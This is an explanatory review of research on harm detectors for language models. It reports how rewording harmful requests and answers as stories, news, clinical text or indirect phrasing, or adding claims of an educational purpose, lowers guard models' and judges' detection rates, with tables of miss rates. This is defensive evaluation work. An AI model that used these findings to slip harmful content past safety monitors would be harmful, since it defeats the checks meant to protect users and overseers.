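# Clinical, academic and fictional wording as a weakness of AI harm detection

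## What registers and harm detectors are

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use harm detectors in addition to the model's own refusals of dangerous requests. A harm detector is software that scores a piece of text for harm, such as a request for help with a weapon or an answer that encourages suicide. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model, and a less capable model may answer the requests that those checks block. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar arrangement against cyber abuse, which combines the model's trained refusals, classifiers around the model and offline detection of misuse. Researchers also use harm detectors to grade models in safety tests and to reward them during training.

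People can express the same content in very different words. A detector that has learned to recognise harm mainly in blunt, everyday wording may miss the same harm in a case report or a short story. But it may also be right to flag clinical and literary texts less often, because most of them are harmless even when they describe terrible things. Distinguishing missed harm from a justifiably lower flag rate requires separating some terms that people often use interchangeably.

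### Register, topic, purpose and explicitness

A register is a variety of language "associated with a particular situation of use", according to the textbook definition by the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad, which *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) adopts. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes register from dialect, which depends on who is speaking, and from period, which depends on when they speak. The features of a register serve its situation. For example, a nurse abbreviates because the next reader is in a hurry and knows the abbreviations.

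Take a plain sentence: "My neighbour's dog barked all night and I couldn't sleep."

- **Clinical note:** "Pt reports one night of poor sleep, attributes this to barking of neighbour's dog."
- **Abstract:** "We describe a single case of acute sleep loss associated with nocturnal barking by a neighbouring dog."
- **Legal clause:** "Whereas the Respondent's dog did bark throughout the night, thereby depriving the Complainant of sleep;"
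- **Story:** "At four the dog next door was still barking, and Ruth gave up on sleep and went to find the kettle."

Register can change while the topic stays the same. A question about insulin typed in slang, for example, has a medical topic but not a clinical register. In natural text, though, particular registers often go with particular topics, as Grieve and colleagues point out. If a detector misses a lot of harm in medical journals, the cause might therefore be the topic or the register.

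A stated purpose is what a user says a text is for. It is separate from register, since a user can add "for a novel" to the plain sentence without changing the rest of its wording, or write the story version without stating a purpose. The two are easy to confuse because Biber and Conrad count communicative purpose as part of a register. They mean the purpose a text actually serves in its situation, whereas a stated purpose is a claim that may be false.

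Explicitness is harder to separate from register. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) defines it as how directly a text's wording states its aim, whatever the text is asking for. The clinical note above is as explicit about the dog as the plain sentence. A vaguer note ("Pt had an unsettled night") would keep the clinical register but be less explicit. Karne found that explicitness alone changes detectors' verdicts, so an experiment that makes a request both more scholarly and less direct can't show which change was responsible.

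### Where each kind of detector sits

The simplest arrangement is a moderation service, a classifier that a company hosts and other developers call over the internet, often before passing the user's text to a model. Google's Perspective API, which returns toxicity scores, is a well-known example.

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. A guard can screen the request before the main model reads it, or the answer afterwards. Some guards also predict whether an answer is a refusal (Feng, Zang and colleagues, *When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026). An answer can look harmless without its request, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built an "exchange classifier" at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). It first assesses the request, then reads the answer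 in batches as the model produces it, using the conversation as context.

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version that takes each token's activations from one layer near the middle, multiplies them by learned weights, and averages the results over the text. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. The team's best probes performed about as well as a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google DeepMind now uses probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. Probes were weaker on text unlike their training examples. Those trained on short prompts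 did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them.

A safety judge is a model that grades another model's answers outside the live product, in an evaluation or as a training reward. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, language models wrote a checklist for each dangerous question and then counted how many items an answer satisfied. An answer counted as harmful if it reached half the score of an unprotected model's answer.

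Deployed systems often chain detectors together. Kramár and colleagues used a cheap probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, under a tenth of inputs, to a language model. This saves a great deal of money, but if a register leads the probe to score a harmful text as clearly safe, the text never reaches the language model, which is the better classifier.

### A missed flag and a missing refusal

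A detector fails when it lets harmful text through, while a model fails when it answers a harmful request. Many studies of wording test only the model. They reword a request and count how often the model complies, but don't test the detectors that screen requests before they reach it. Karne criticizes all the earlier work on persuasive and past-tense rewording for this omission.

The two failures are related, though. Karne ran four guard models, two activation probes and Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. All seven caught a higher share of the requests the model would refuse than of those it would answer, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Catching a request the model would have refused anyway adds little protection.

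Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treated refusal as a detector. They set each monitor to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted how many harmful prompts each one caught. Monitors that read the activations just before the answer begins caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. But this advantage tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals in unusual wording that the team's phrase-matching had counted as answers. A probe of this kind may largely be detecting a refusal the model was already about to give.

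### From score to verdict

Most detectors produce a number, and an operator picks a threshold above which the number counts as a flag. For the Gemini probes the rule is

flag the text if σ(f(X) + b) > τ,

where X stands for the activations, f is the probe's raw score, b is a learned constant, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. Moving τ changes the verdicts without changing anything the detector has learned.

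Two error rates describe the result. The miss rate is the share of truly harmful items that the detector passes as safe (papers call it the false negative rate), and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Suppose someone tests a detector on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, first in plain wording and then with every request rewritten as a clinical note:

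| Wording | Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Miss rate | Harmless items flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 85 | 15% | 50 | 5% |
| Plain | 0.8 | 70 | 30% | 10 | 1% |
| Clinical | 0.8 | 45 | 55% | 4 | 0.4% |

This detector's recall in plain wording is 70% at a 1% false alarm rate. The register gap is the miss rate in one register minus the miss rate in plain wording, with the harm held fixed. At the 0.8 threshold, the gap is 55 − 30 = 25 percentage points.

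The last column shows that harmless clinical notes also trigger fewer flags, so the detector may simply give every clinical text a lower score. One could check this by lowering the threshold for clinical notes until the detector again flagged 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones. If recall returned to 70%, the detector could still tell harmful notes from harmless ones, and a separate threshold would close the gap, but no threshold would close it if recall stayed at 50%.

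Thresholds vary widely between studies, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without its threshold. Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chats, while Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC can make a detector look better than it performs at a strict threshold. On one of Karne's sets of harmful requests, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.85 but flagged only 40% of the requests at the 1% setting.

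Users notice when a detector flags harmless text. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut diversions of biology queries to a weaker model by about 85%, and everyday health questions were among those that benefited most. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the opposite change, a new classifier that flags harmless coding work more often. Medical text may be flagged less often because the classifier is better or because its threshold is looser, and only the miss rate on harmful medical text distinguishes the two.

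### How often guard models miss harm

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 openly available guards on 79,331 English prompts about violence, hate speech, self-harm and similar subjects. The guards missed 16% to 84% of the harmful prompts, with a median of about 38%. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for recall and for precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

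| Guard model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4B) | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 26% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 31% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 55% | 12% |
| Llama Guard (12B) | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 75% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT (110M) | 84% | 10% |

(The figures in brackets are model sizes, in millions or billions of parameters.) Much of the spread comes from where each guard's boundary between safe and unsafe lies. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", between the two, which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe raises the guard's miss rate from 16% to 53% and moves it from first place to tenth.

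There is also some reason to doubt the labels. About 73% of the "unsafe" prompts, and all of the safe ones, come from a collection whose labels are based on Perspective API scores, so a "miss" there often means only that two classifiers disagree. On the 11,553 prompts labelled by human annotators, the median miss rate was about 17%, less than half the overall figure. This lower rate is probably a better guide to how a typical open guard handles plainly harmful requests, but the subset contains no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

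Llama Guard missed 19% of the items in categories of harm labeled explicit and 83% in those labeled implicit. The gap may reflect a weakness with indirect language, but the two groups of categories contain different harms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording.

### Shortcut learning

Wording can affect a harm detector if the detector has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. If the harmful examples in a training set are blunt and the harmless ones polished, a classifier that learns "blunt means harmful" will score almost perfectly, both in training and on any test drawn from the same source. But it will miss harmful text in polished prose and flag harmless text in blunt prose.

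Real training data contain patterns of this sort. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the data behind WildGuard, where safe examples are typically questions and harmful ones typically commands. For each word w and label y they computed

p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

which is large when a word is common and turns up much more under one label than chance would predict. The five strongest signs of the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The team then assembled meaningless strings of words from the harmful list. Such a string asks for nothing, yet WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of the strings as the number of listed words grew.

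They also tried to subtract the effect. Shuffling a prompt's words destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, so the guard's score on the shuffled version estimates how much vocabulary alone contributes. Removing that contribution for harm-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, because the vocabulary cues had been helping it detect real harm. Guards learn such cues in training because they are informative, so a guard stripped of them misses more harmful prompts.

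The answers in training data can also be imbalanced. Feng and colleagues counted 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, all labeled "unharmful". Guards trained on such data tended to treat refusal language as evidence of safety, even when the rest of the answer was harmful. This tendency was much weaker in guards trained on a set with more varied safe answers.

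Activation probes draw on the model's own processing of the text, but the evidence so far suggests that they still rely on vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports probes whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the experimenters removed telltale vocabulary. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the probes mostly ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, so the editing may have done more than delete a clue. Mishra and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models they tested, when Latent Guard read the activations at the end of the request. Benchmark scores can hide this kind of weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), the best of ten guards scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on newly written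 ones.

These experiments do not establish a register effect, because they changed vocabulary, sentence form or the novelty of the prompts, and none tested a fixed set of harms rewritten as clinical notes or legal briefs. Shortcut learning makes register gaps plausible, but their size and direction still need to be measured. For example, a guard that has learned to associate question marks with safety might flag a clinical note, which seldom contains one, more readily than a chatty question.

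### What counts as a systematic blind spot

A register is a systematic blind spot if different detectors miss harmful text written in it more often than plainly worded text that people have labelled as equally harmful.

Human labels matter because a classifier used for labeling can have the same weakness as the detector under test. If both judge a harmful abstract to be safe, it is recorded as harmless and the detector's miss isn't counted. Keeping the harm fixed matters because rewriting often changes content. A story may leave out the quantities and steps that made the original dangerous, so a detector is right to flag it less often. A lower flag rate can also be justified when the content rules, the written rules that a detector is meant to enforce, exempt educational, medical or artistic material, and any objection is then to the rules rather than the detector.

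The miss rate should also be reported with the false alarm rate for the same register because, as in the worked example, a detector may score all clinical text lower and still rank the harmful notes above the harmless ones.

When the same weakness recurs across detectors, it can be attributed to the register rather than to an accident of one training set. Recurrence also matters in practice, because developers combine detectors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs of Karne's seven monitors, both monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict.

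## Harmful answers retold as stories and as news reports

A small experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues took answers that people had already labelled as harmful or harmless, had a language model rewrite them in new styles, and ran four safety judges on both versions.

The answers came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of dangerous requests and model answers in which three annotators labelled each answer by majority vote. The team drew 100 answers at random, half of them harmful. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the information. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels. The two sets of labels agreed completely for the lists and stories, and 99% of the time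 for the news reports.

Three of the judges were guard models: Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The fourth was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, another public set of dangerous requests. The counts in the table below are calculated from the paper's rates, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Judge | Style | Misses (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Accuracy | F1 |
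|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Original | 6 (12%) | 11 (22%) | 83% | 0.84 |
| | List | 7 (14%) | 8 (16%) | 85% | 0.85 |
| | News | 12 (24%) | 10 (20%) | 78% | 0.77 |
| | Story | 18 (36%) | 7 (14%) | 75% | 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma | Original | 25 (50%) | 5 (10%) | 70% | 0.63 |
| | List | 24 (48%) | 5 (10%) | 71% | 0.64 |
| | News | 26 (52%) | 4 (8%) | 70% | 0.62 |
| | Story | 35 (70%) | 2 (4%) | 63% | 0.45 |
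| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 2 (4%) | 6 (12%) | 92% | 0.92 |
| | List | 1 (2%) | 6 (12%) | 93% | 0.93 |
| | News | 2 (4%) | 8 (16%) | 90% | 0.91 |
| | Story | 1 (2%) | 9 (18%) | 90% | 0.91 |
| WildGuard | Original | 1 (2%) | 6 (12%) | 93% | 0.93 |
| | List | 1 (2%) | 5 (10%) | 94% | 0.94 |
| | News | 1 (2%) | 5 (10%) | 94% | 0.94 |
| | Story | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) | 91% | 0.91 |

Storytelling produced a register gap of 24 percentage points for HarmBench's judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 had a small gap in the opposite direction. It missed one harmful story, compared with two harmful originals, and wrongly flagged nine harmless stories, compared with six harmless originals. News style doubled the number of harmful answers that HarmBench's judge missed but hardly changed the number the other three missed. Lists barely affected any of the four.

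### How much fifty harmful answers can show

Each story is a rewrite of one of the originals, so the better test of HarmBench's 24-point gap compares them pair by pair. The paper reports only totals, so the results for each pair are unknown. A rise from 6 misses to 18 could mean that the judge missed the same 6 answers plus 12 more, or, at the other extreme, that it caught all 6 of its earlier misses and missed 18 others. Treating the stories and the originals as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 40 points for the gap.

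It is still possible to work out the range. McNemar's test asks how often so lopsided a split would occur if rewriting were equally likely to push a verdict in either direction. These are the two-sided p-values for the most and least favourable pairings:

| Comparison with the originals | Misses | Smallest possible p | Largest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, story | 6 to 18 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
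| ShieldGemma, story | 25 to 35 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| WildGuard, story | 1 to 6 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| HarmBench, news | 6 to 12 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the story effect on HarmBench's judge, and the effect on ShieldGemma is probably real. WildGuard's gap and the news result are suggestive at best. Llama Guard 3 missed only 1 of 50 stories, but that is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%, so it doesn't show that the model is immune. The sample is too small to rank the judges by how well they detect harm in stories.

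The rewriting may have changed more than style. JailbreakBench was public before the three guard models came out, and Eiras and colleagues point out that some of the models may have trained on it or on similar data. That would make the original answers easier to judge than the rewritten ones. The lists are a partial check, because they were also new text and only HarmBench's judge missed more of them than of the originals, by one. But a list may stay closer to the original wording than a story does. A story could also have lost some of the dangerous detail, and the human labels wouldn't show this because they record only whether an answer is harmful.

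The three judges that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. They may therefore simply have scored every story lower. A standard measure of how well a judge separates harmful from harmless text, wherever its threshold lies, is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. By this measure ShieldGemma barely changed (1.3 on the originals, 1.2 on the stories), so a lower threshold for stories might recover most of what it lost. HarmBench's judge fell from 1.9 to 1.4 and WildGuard from 3.2 to 2.7, which no change of threshold would repair. These figures rest on a handful of false alarms, though, and I wouldn't lean on the second decimal or even much on the first.

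### Newer judges

All four of these judges date from 2024. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, on 600 JailbreakBench replies. The researchers added a short fixed text before or after each reply and left the reply itself unchanged, so the harm could not change. The additions changed a reply's framing but not its register, and one of them in effect stated a purpose.

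The results varied widely between judges. Llama Guard 4 reversed 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts (34 of 277) when the added text claimed an educational setting. No addition changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% of replies on which its verdict changed when the same input was repeated. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed at most 0.4% of its correct verdicts on harmful replies, and some additions led it to catch replies it had previously missed.

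GPT-4o-mini did worst among the language models, reversing 19.9% when the addition opened like a refusal. A likely explanation for such errors, from *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), is that models often apologise when they refuse, so apologies go together with safe answers in the data. A shorter grading prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing, cut the reversals to 1.7%. This simple fix matters wherever a model's verdicts are used, including as a training reward.

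The large failures came from additions that made a new claim. Additions that only changed the tone had much smaller effects: 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.6% or less for the other language-model judges. This is some reason to expect less trouble from a change of style alone, but adding a sentence to set the tone changes a reply far less than rewriting all of it as a story.

Llama Guard 4's reversals were most common on replies about privacy and disinformation, at about a third of each, and there were none on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judges are more reliable when harmful content looks like code than when it is prose. In their human check, annotators confirmed that 90 of 100 reversals were the judge's mistake. The other ten involved role-play replies that JailbreakBench's classifier had mislabelled as refusals, although a human found usable harmful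 content in them.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels instead of using a classifier's. They tested HarmBench's judge, Llama Guard 3 and two other judges on answers that different models had given under different attacks. Answers that complied while presenting the material as fictional counted as harmful. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance as the source of the answers changed, a much worse result than the one in *Know Thy Judge*. But the annotators saw only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. That filter makes the task harder by removing the easy harmless answers. It also removes any harmful story that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't measure how often that happens.

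### Transformed answers in Chinese

Another recent comparison of judges, *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses Chinese text. The researchers wrote 538 risky queries and altered them in 21 ways. Some alterations added role-play or fictional scenes, some asked for a particular genre, and some scrambled or encoded the text. Four language models answered all the queries, and seven judges then graded about 35,000 answers to the altered ones. The miss rates here are calculated from the paper's recall figures.

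| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 40% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 53% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 55% | 7% |
| PolyGuard | 57% | 69% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 8% |
| NeMo Guard | 74% | 6% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 3% |

WildGuard, which missed 1 of 50 plain English answers in *Know Thy Judge*, missed more than three quarters in this benchmark. The two studies differ in language, content rules and types of harm, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of style. The benchmark also lacks a plain-wording baseline, because only 39 answers to the unaltered queries were harmful, too few to estimate a miss rate for each judge.

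The judges' failures depended on how the answers were transformed. All seven missed at least 74% of the harmful answers that hid their message in the arrangement of the text. Most of them did better on answers to several role-play prompts. PolyGuard's recall on those answers was high, but it also flagged at least 98% of the harmless answers to three of the prompts, so this is little evidence that it could tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

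Literary wording wasn't especially effective at getting harmful answers from the models. About 10% of answers were harmful when the query asked for a set genre, such as a report or a literary form, and 16% when it nested the request inside layers of fiction, compared with 20% across all the transformations. The paper plots the judges' miss rates for these two groups but doesn't print the values. Anyone could calculate them, because Yang and colleagues have released every verdict with the name of the transformation.

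The labels warrant some caution. Stronger language models assigned them first, and experts then checked samples, checking more where the models had disagreed. The rules are also strict about repeated content. One query was a request to translate a sentence that described smoking as one of life's pleasures and talk of its dangers as mere panic. The translation was accurate but was labelled unsafe because it had no warning. YuFeng-XGuard rated it safe and MD-Judge flagged it, and many people would agree with YuFeng-XGuard's rating. A character in a novel could easily say the same thing, which is why some content rules exempt fiction.

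### Guard models on fiction and role-play

Few studies directly test guard models on fiction, and none of the results below measures a register gap. In *Voices Across Registers* (2026), Luo, Shi and colleagues reported that four judges disagreed about the same narrative answers, rating between about 53% and 69% of them unsafe. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues found that literary and scholarly reframing raised the share of unsafe answers from about 4% to about 55% across 31 models, but they were measuring how the models answer, not how well detectors work.

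The clearest evidence of misses comes from a guard model's own developers. *GLiGuard* (2026) includes a manual review of the guard's errors on five benchmarks. Several of the harmful requests the guard missed were embedded in elaborate fictional narratives or role-play, and the developers suspect that the length and sophistication of the narrative diluted the signs of harm. They also found misses caused by indirect phrasing, and many apparent misses where the benchmark's label was doubtful. Fiction is therefore a plausible weak point, but the developers give no rates, so the review doesn't show how large the weakness is.

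A low flag rate on fiction doesn't necessarily mean the text is harmless, because the guard model may miss harm in dialogue. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged under 0.7% of the lines that models generated in character, even when the characters were immoral. The paper takes this as evidence that its method for making characters more vivid adds no real harm. That may well be true, since a villain's threats rarely help anyone hurt a real person. But nobody labelled the lines by hand, so the paper can't rule out that Llama Guard 4 missed harmful ones.

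Other detectors have the opposite problem and flag harmless fiction. The safeguard model in *YouthSafe* (2025), built for young people's conversations with AI, sometimes misclassified role-play with film characters as real threats, apparently because of words such as "victims" and "murder". *Rushes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure Content Safety service gave a low-severity flag to 28.7% of 3,982 passages of interactive fiction, and attributes this to ordinary genre material such as science-fiction combat. The authors had read and approved every passage. A low violence score may be accurate for a fight scene, but an operator who blocked everything above zero would lose more than a quarter of these harmless passages.

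Even a low rate of false alarms on fiction produces many errors, because people ask chatbots for it so often. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found requests for fiction in 195,271 of about 573,000 English-language conversations (34%), using a broad definition that includes anything imaginative or speculative. If nearly all of those conversations were harmless, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,950 of them.

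## The same harmful request in blunt, direct and indirect wording

Turning an answer into a story changes its vocabulary, length, level of detail and directness at once. Karne tried to change only directness, in requests rather than answers, and measured the effect on the model that receives the requests and the detectors that screen them first. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) had already tested whether detectors classify an answer and its paraphrases the same way, but those paraphrases were meant to keep the original tone. Karne's rewrites deliberately change the tone, always along the same scale.

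### Three wordings of 647 requests

The requests come from three public benchmarks: 286 from StrongREJECT, 193 from Aegis 2.0 and 168 from HarmBench. A blunt version states the harmful aim outright, a direct one names it neutrally, and an indirect one only implies it. Claude Opus 5 classified each original request as blunt, direct or indirect, kept it unchanged as that version, and wrote the other two.

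Two Claude models then checked the rewrites. Both had to agree that a rewrite asked for the same thing as the original, in the same detail. They also scored explicitness from 1 to 10, and neighbouring levels had to differ by at least two points. The final averages were 3.3 for indirect wording, 6.2 for direct and 9.1 for blunt. Karne dropped 67 of the 714 starting requests, including 29, mostly about biology, that the rewriting model refused to rewrite.

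Two people checked a sample of 100 sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had much more trouble telling direct from blunt wording, and put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets (guessing would give 17%). The comparison between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the comparison between direct and blunt.

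The target model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It received every version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help. By this count, Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. A user who tried only once would succeed less often. Gemma refused 344 requests all eight times in blunt wording but answered them at least once in direct or indirect wording.

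Softer wording could also make a request milder, which might justify Gemma's answering it. To test this, Karne graded the answers against the original requests instead of the softened versions. Two automatic graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. Two human annotators each judged about 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful. A second target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, answered more requests than Gemma at every level (27, 114 and 482), and it also answered more as the wording softened.

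### Flag rates fall as the model answers more

Karne kept each guard at its 1% false alarm threshold for all three wordings.

| Guard model | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, direct | Flagged, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% |

The miss rate is between 15 points (gpt-oss-safeguard) and 62 points (Llama Guard 3) higher for indirect wording than for direct wording. The small gap for gpt-oss-safeguard may be unreliable, because its scores are so close to the maximum that numerical noise decides some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

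To some extent, the guards give all indirect text a lower score, whether or not it is harmful. On a separate set of 2,000 harmless chats, Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% in the original wording and 0.6% after an indirect rewrite, and Llama Guard 3 went from 1.9% to 0.5%. The guards also get worse at separating harmful from harmless text, as measured by d′. Calculated from these rates and the recall figures for direct and indirect requests, d′ falls from about 3.4 to 2.3 for Qwen3Guard and from 2.8 to 1.5 for Llama Guard 3. These values are rough, since 0.5% of 2,000 is only ten chats, but they suggest that a separate threshold for indirect text would recover only part of the lost recall.

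Lowering the threshold for flagging all text helps some guards a great deal. At a 10% false alarm rate, WildGuard let through 39 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when softened, down from 177 at 1%. Qwen3Guard let through 85, down from 245, while Llama Guard 3 still let through 272. Karne correctly stresses that every guard still caught refused requests more often than answered ones at this setting, but an operator would care more about WildGuard's drop from 177 to 39. The obstacle is the number of false alarms, since flagging one harmless chat in ten is a hundred times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues set for their exchange classifier.

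The counts also depend on which harmless chats Karne used to set the thresholds. With chats from a different public collection, holding the false alarm rate at 1% required stricter thresholds. WildGuard then passed 258 of the 344, and Qwen3Guard passed 330.

### Recall on the requests a model would answer

Because catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little, Karne reports conditional recall, the share of harmful requests a detector flags among those the target model answers. Ordinary recall mixes this figure with another one:

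recall = (1 − a) × recall on refused requests + a × recall on answered requests,

where a is the share of requests that the model answers. In blunt wording a is 12/647, under 2%, so a guard could miss all twelve answered requests and lose less than two points of recall. Llama Guard 3 missed half of them and still scored 94%. In indirect wording a is 53%, and the weakness shows:

| Detector | Recall on 307 refused requests | Recall on 340 answered requests | Passed, of the 344 answered only when softened |
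|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Standard benchmarks contain very few indirect requests, the kind that guards tend to miss. Of Karne's 647 original requests, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. Young had earlier complained that benchmarks favour obvious requests that models would refuse even without a guard. The five best guards in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues caught 99% to 100% of 103 HarmBench requests, and WildGuard caught all of them. But WildGuard flagged only about 65% of Karne's indirect versions of 168 HarmBench requests. Karne's strict threshold explains little of that difference, because WildGuard flagged 99% of the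 blunt versions at the same threshold. Its AUROC on the indirect versions was still 0.96.

Conditional recall compares different requests, those Gemma refused and those it answered at the same level of wording. If Gemma answers the milder ones and the guards flag the worse ones, recall will be lower on answered requests even if wording plays no part. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and in each category the four guards together caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. The mix of topics therefore can't explain the whole difference, but severity also varies within a category. The rewriting results don't have this problem because they compare different wordings of the same request.

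The measure also depends on both the guard and the model it protects. Llama Guard 3 was 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that Gemma refused as one that Gemma answered. For Qwen3-32B, the ratio was 3.4, even though the guard's scores were the same.

### Why activation probes barely helped

The target model's activations might represent the aim of a request even when the wording hides it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which identified one direction in activation space for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could lead it to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgement that the instructions were harmless. Latent Guard rests on the idea that a detector reading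 the harmfulness direction could, in principle, catch a harmful request that the model was about to answer.

In Karne's tests, softer wording lowered the harmfulness reading itself. Karne measured the reading in standard deviations of the harmless chats, and Latent Guard's 1% threshold was 2.1 on that scale. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered in a softer version, the reading averaged 3.8 standard deviations lower than for the blunt version. A detector built on this reading will tend to miss the requests that the model itself misclassifies as harmless.

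Probes may also depend heavily on how harmful requests are usually phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of benchmark requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar. On AdvBench and HarmBench requests, the probes' accuracy fell from about 99% to between 21% and 37% because they still flagged the harmless versions. Accuracy returned to between 83% and 100% after GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless text, which suggests that the form of the requests had caused the errors.

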